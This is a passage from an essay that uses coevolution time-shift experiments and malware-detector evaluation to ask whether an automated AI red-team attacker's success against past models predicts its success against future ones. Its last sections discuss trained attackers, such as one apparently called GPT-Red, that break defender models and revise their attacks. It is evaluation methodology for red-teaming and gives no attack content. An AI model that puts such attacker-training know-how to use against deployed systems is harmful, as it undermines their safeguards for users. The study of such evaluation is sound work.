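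A loss everywhere would mean the attacker had specialised in family A at the expense of everything else. Slingshot seems to have specialised at the expense of the three models where it fell below its baseline.

If the attacker improved only against the older models, it would have learned to exploit weaknesses outside its own family, but only ones that the newer models no longer have. Its wins over yesterday's defenders would not be due to shared ancestry, but it would be no better against today's models than the attacker it started from.

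## Whether beating past defenders predicts beating future ones

Developers most want to know how an attacker will do against defenders that nobody has trained yet. They can't test that directly, but they can take an attacker from the middle of a finished contest and run it against later defenders. Microbiologists have done this with frozen bacteria and viruses for more than twenty years, and security researchers do something similar with dated collections of malicious software. In both fields, good results against past opponents have often been a poor guide to results against later ones.

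### Opponents from the past and the future

In a time-shift experiment, biologists let two species evolve together and freeze samples of both along the way. Afterwards they thaw the samples and test one species against opponents from its past, present and future. For example, they can test a virus from week 5 against bacteria from week 10, which it never met during the experiment.

Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, describe two patterns to look for. In an arms race, each side keeps adding improvements that work against all earlier opponents, so an attacker does steadily better the older its defender is. Under fluctuating selection, the advantage goes to whatever is rare. Attackers adapt to the most common kind of defender, a rarer kind then spreads because few attackers can beat it, and eventually the attackers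 catch up with that kind too. An attacker's success rises and falls with the defender's date, often with a peak or a dip near the present. (Either process can produce the Red Queen effect, in which success against current opponents stays the same.)

Their simplest model of fluctuating selection has two kinds of attacker and two kinds of defender, and each kind of attacker beats the matching kind of defender. The share of each kind goes up and down in a regular wave, and the attackers' wave lags behind the defenders'. If the wave repeats every T dates and the lag is L dates, an attacker from D dates after its defender succeeds on average at a rate of

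1/2 + k cos(2π(D − L)/T)

where k is larger if the shares swing further. The rate is highest when D equals L, because attackers are best suited to the defenders of one lag earlier.

The invented example below uses T = 8, L = 2 and k = 0.25. In the arms race beside it, the attacker's odds of success triple for every two dates the attacker gains on the defender.

| Attacker's date minus defender's date | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
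|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Fluctuating selection | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The two histories give the same results at −2, 0 and 2, so a developer who tested an attacker on current defenders and on those from two dates ago could not tell which history they were in. But against defenders from six dates later, the attacker would have almost no chance in the arms race and would win three times out of four under fluctuating selection.

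Widely spaced samples can also hide fluctuating selection. Someone who froze a sample only every eight dates would measure 50 per cent each time and might conclude that nothing had changed. Pooling samples from different dates hides the pattern too. In the model of Gandon and colleagues, pooling both sides over half a cycle shrinks the swings to about 41 per cent of their true size, and pooling over a whole cycle removes them.

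Old defenders can be harder to beat than current ones. In a study discussed by Gandon and colleagues, researchers revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of pond sediment covering about 30 years. The parasites infected fleas of their own time better than earlier or later fleas. In the model, this can happen only if the parasites lag less than a quarter of a cycle behind their hosts, so these parasites were probably keeping up closely.

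A defender can also defeat a recent attacker while remaining vulnerable to an older one. In a patient with long-term hepatitis C, antibodies taken in 1990 neutralised neither the 1977 virus nor the 1990 virus. Antibodies taken a year later neutralised the 1990 virus but still not the 1977 one.

### Arms races that slowed down

A much-studied laboratory arms race is between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. Buckling and Rainey published time-shift results for this pair in 2002. Viruses from later in the experiment infected a given population of bacteria better than its own contemporaries did, and viruses from earlier did worse. The pattern held even for samples ten transfers apart, or about 70 bacterial generations. (A transfer moves some of the culture into fresh medium.)

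Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, studied the same bacterium and virus for longer, over sixty rounds according to the review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025). The contest began as an arms race, but the race slowed and fluctuating selection became more important. Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist. A virus that can infect many kinds of bacteria may reproduce less well in each of them, so at some point a virus that specialises in whichever kind is common does better.

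A forecast based on the early rounds would therefore have been wrong about the later ones, even if every early measurement was correct. Each new virus was better at infecting past bacteria, but the process that made it better was coming to an end.

Laboratory conditions also affect which pattern appears. *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere* (Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which richer food made the results look more like an arms race. Shaking the cultures, which brings viruses and bacteria into contact more often, had the same effect, while cultures left to stand showed fluctuating selection. So even a long record of steady progress may not continue if conditions change.

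*Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that in early experiments with *E. coli* and its viruses, the viruses adapted at most once before the bacteria ended the contest by evolving a resistance that the viruses never overcame. The resistance typically came from a change to the surface molecule that the virus attaches to. A virus's success against earlier bacteria did not predict whether it could infect the resistant ones.

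Researchers can look for possible cycles without waiting for the future. Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014), in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, tested nine strains of a toxic alga against ten strains of a parasite, with four flasks for each of the 90 pairings. Some of the variation in how well the algae and parasites did came from the particular pairing, beyond the general strength of either strain. About three quarters of this pairing-specific variation came from changes in ranking, where one alga coped better than another with parasite A but worse with parasite B.

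Cycles need such reversals, which let a strain that is losing now do well once its opponents change. Råberg and colleagues conclude that this system has high potential for cycling, though the experiment can't show that the algae and parasites have cycled.

### Viruses that did best against last month's bacteria

The horse chestnut trees described earlier provide a case outside the laboratory. Koskella took viruses from the leaves of eight trees in September and tested them on bacteria from the same month and from each of the three months before. The viruses were best at infecting bacteria from August and did less well against those from June or July. Koskella and Parr add that the August peak appeared only when the bacteria came from the same tree as the viruses.

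An attacker that has just overtaken a defender looks strongest when its developer tests it on that defender. The result is real, but it overstates how well the attacker would do against older defenders and possibly against newer ones.

The bacteria followed a different pattern, since those from September resisted viruses from every earlier month better than they resisted September's. Koskella and Parr tested 737 of the bacteria against 32 virus samples, one for each tree and month, and found no clear difference in resistance between viruses from the bacteria's own tree and those from other trees. Yet the bacteria became no more resistant to the current viruses from their own tree, which about 90 per cent resisted in July and about 89 per cent in September.

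The attackers' gains seemed to wear off within months, while the defenders' gains lasted. Koskella and Parr suggest this is because a virus needs a specific way of attaching to each kind of cell, whereas a bacterium that loses or alters an attachment site can resist every virus that uses that site. They also point out that four months may have been too short to see the bacteria lose their resistance.

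Dewald-Wang and colleagues checked this by sampling the same trees once a year for four years. They collected 3,072 bacteria and tested each one against viruses collected from its own tree in all four years. The bacteria still tended to resist past viruses better and future viruses less well, while the viruses weren't consistently better at infecting past bacteria. Only 163 of the bacteria were susceptible to any of the viruses, so the evidence comes from a small part of the sample. But the result makes it less likely that the short season alone explains the difference between bacteria and viruses.

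This is a reason to measure attackers and defenders separately in red teaming. Evidence that a company's newer models still resist old attackers doesn't show that its newer attackers can still break old models, or vice versa.

### A defence that weakened and recovered

Ford, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen*, found fluctuations over a much shorter time. They infected tiny worms with the pathogen *Staphylococcus aureus* and a second bacterium, *Enterococcus faecalis*, which protects the worms by suppressing the pathogen. After 24 hours they collected both bacteria from dead worms and used them to infect a fresh batch. They repeated this for ten rounds in five separate populations. The worms always came from the same stock, so only the bacteria could evolve.

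They then matched the pathogen from passage 7 with defensive microbes from passages 4 to 10. Microbes from passage 8 suppressed it better than those from passage 5, as expected if the defenders were improving. But microbes from passage 4 also suppressed it better than those from passage 5. A researcher who tested only two passages could therefore have reported either progress or decline, depending on which two they chose.

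The pathogen showed the same pattern. When Ford and colleagues fixed the defensive microbe at passage 7, pathogens from passages 4 and 8 suppressed it better than those from passage 5. Pathogens from passage 9 did worse than those from passage 8.

Ford and colleagues infer that the kinds of bacteria common at passage 4 became rare and then common again by passage 8. They sequenced 40 bacteria of each species from every population at passages 5 and 10, and most of the mutations common at passage 5 were rare or gone by passage 10. This confirms that the populations changed quickly, but it doesn't show that the same bacteria came back, because they didn't sequence passage 4 or passage 8. A few mutations spread through almost the whole population and stayed, which suggests that some lasting improvement may have occurred at the same time.

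### Better against the past and worse against the present

So far, tests against past opponents have missed things mainly because they covered too few dates. More seriously, an experiment with worms and a different pathogen shows that evolution can improve results against an old opponent while worsening them against a newer one.

In *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, Papkou, Schalkowski and colleagues (2021) let worms evolve for 23 generations alongside the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. They kept 16 populations at each of several sizes and measured fertility by how many eggs the infected worms carried. In the large populations, evolution raised the worms' fertility when they faced pathogens from the first transfer but lowered it when they faced pathogens from the tenth.

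The experiment also included worms that evolved against a pathogen that never changed. Papkou and colleagues tested these worms and the coevolved worms against the original pathogen and found no significant difference between them. So this test couldn't distinguish defenders that had faced an escalating attacker from those that had faced a fixed one. Only the time-shift tests showed how the worms and pathogens had been adapting to each other.

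*Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community* (Erdos, Padfield and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing prediction directly. The researchers grew two soil bacteria together for ten weeks. *Variovorax* is the attacker because it benefits from substances that *Pseudomonas* produces and slows the growth of *Pseudomonas*. Eight pairs evolved alone and eight evolved alongside three other species, but contamination left only five of those communities for analysis. The researchers then paired *Variovorax* from the start, week 6 and week 10 with *Pseudomonas* from each of those times, giving nine combinations.

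| Date of the attacker | How the defender's resistance changed as it evolved |
|---|---|
| Start | Fell |
| Week 6 | Rose |
| Week 10 | No significant change |

The defenders got better at resisting the week-6 attackers, but this didn't help them against older attackers, and the experiment detected no benefit against newer ones. Defenders with ten weeks of practice did no better against week-10 attackers than the original, unpractised defenders. With so few populations, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

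The attackers' gains lasted longer. Attackers from weeks 6 and 10 both did better against the original defenders than the original attackers had. But in the communities, the week-10 attackers did worse against those defenders than the week-6 attackers. Erdos and colleagues suggest that the attackers may have lost some of their earlier ability as they adapted to the other species. A developer who compared only the original and latest attackers against the original defender would see a clear gain but miss a recent loss like this one.

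### Malware detectors and the calendar

A malware detector learns from examples to tell malicious software from harmless software. Once its developers release it, it has to deal with malware that didn't exist when they trained it, so for as long as it is in use, an older defender is facing newer attackers.

Researchers often used to test detectors in a way that hid this. They shuffled samples from all dates, trained the detector on most of them and tested it on the rest. Malware comes in families of close variants, so a detector could train on a variant from December and then get credit for recognising a relative from the previous March.

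Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect in *TESSERACT* (2019), using about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. They proposed three rules for a realistic test.

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- The malicious and harmless samples in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise, the detector may only be telling old software from new.
- Malware must make up a realistic share of the test. If a detector catches 90 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless apps, 98 per cent of its alarms are correct when half the apps are malware, but only 83 per cent when a tenth are.

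Published scores had reached 0.99 on a scale where 1 means a detector catches all malware and raises no false alarms. Drebin, a well-known detector of the time, scored about 0.9 on the shuffled test. Pendlebury and colleagues then trained it on one year of apps and tested it on apps from each of the next 24 months. Its score fell as the apps got newer and averaged about 0.6.

Malware authors could not have caused this decline by adapting to Pendlebury and colleagues' copy of Drebin, because the researchers trained it after all the apps had come out. Some malware authors may have been evading commercial antivirus programs or the published version of Drebin, and their tricks may have worked on the copy too. The rest of the decline must come from software changing for other reasons, such as new versions of Android, new programming libraries or a shift to different kinds of fraud.

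Dates and scores alone can't show whether a detector got worse because software changed in ordinary ways or because attackers adapted to it. If false alarms on harmless apps rise over time, ordinary change is at least part of the explanation, because the developers of those apps usually have no reason to fool a detector. Comparing successive versions of one malicious program would also help, particularly if its author kept its function and changed only the features the detector relied on.

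The cleanest evidence that attackers adapt to a detector would come from comparing it with one that was never released. A company could train two equally good detectors on the same samples, release one at random, and keep the other private. Ordinary changes in malware should affect both about equally on average, so if new malware gets past the released detector more often, attackers have probably adapted to it. The gap would understate how much they had adapted, since a trick that fools one detector often fools the other. The two detectors could also differ by chance, so the company would need to repeat the comparison with several pairs.

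Biologists include similar controls. Ford and colleagues also let each bacterium evolve without the other, as did Erdos and colleagues. In both experiments, signs of adaptation to a particular opponent appeared only when the two species had evolved together.

### What carries over to trained attackers

As in these examples, trained AI attackers and their defenders change in response to each other, so an attacker's record against past defenders may not predict how it will do against the next one. GPT-Red broke nearly all the earlier OpenAI models it faced, but its direct attacks almost never worked on GPT-5.6, which had trained on attacks from GPT-Red.

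Other parts of the comparison are weaker, including how opponents are chosen. Bacteria and viruses mostly meet their contemporaries, and they keep an old ability only if it is still useful or barely reduces their fitness. A developer can save old defenders and keep training the attacker against them, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's league. A virus that can still infect bacteria its ancestors last met long ago has kept that ability without practice, while an attacker's wins against the defenders in its training archive show only that the training worked.

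The developer's complete archive helps with forecasting because the developer can go back to any date in a finished run, rank the attackers on the defenders available then, and check whether the ranking holds for later defenders. The check is fair only if the developer follows the first of the rules for malware and chooses attackers, prompts and settings without using later results. Repeating the check from many dates would show how far ahead the rankings can be trusted, since they might hold for the next five checkpoints but be useless after twenty.

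A forecast that works well within one training run may not extend to the next release, because a new model may have a different base model, training data and tools, while neighbouring checkpoints differ only by a little more training. A change in the attacker's success could have little to do with either side adapting to the other, as with malware detectors. The developer can separate the causes by keeping the tasks and tools fixed and training a second version of the new model without that attacker's attacks. If the attacker does much worse against the version trained on its attacks, that training explains the difference.

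Because developers can retrain either side, an attacker could also face different future defenders. From the same saved defender, a developer could train three successors: one against the current attacker, one against an unrelated attacker, and one only on ordinary tasks. An attacker that beat all three would be more likely to beat the next release than one that beat a hundred old models. But the developer can also train the next release against that attacker, and no test on past models can predict how well that will work.

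Finally, most of these studies test something close to a replayed attack. A malware sample doesn't change when it is tested against a new detector, and a virus has little time to evolve during a test that lasts one night. GPT-Red can query a new defender and revise its attack before submitting it, so it may stay effective longer than any attack it has already written. To find out, a developer would have to run the same frozen attacker against a series of later defenders, once replaying stored attacks and once letting it query and revise, and compare how quickly the two success rates fall.
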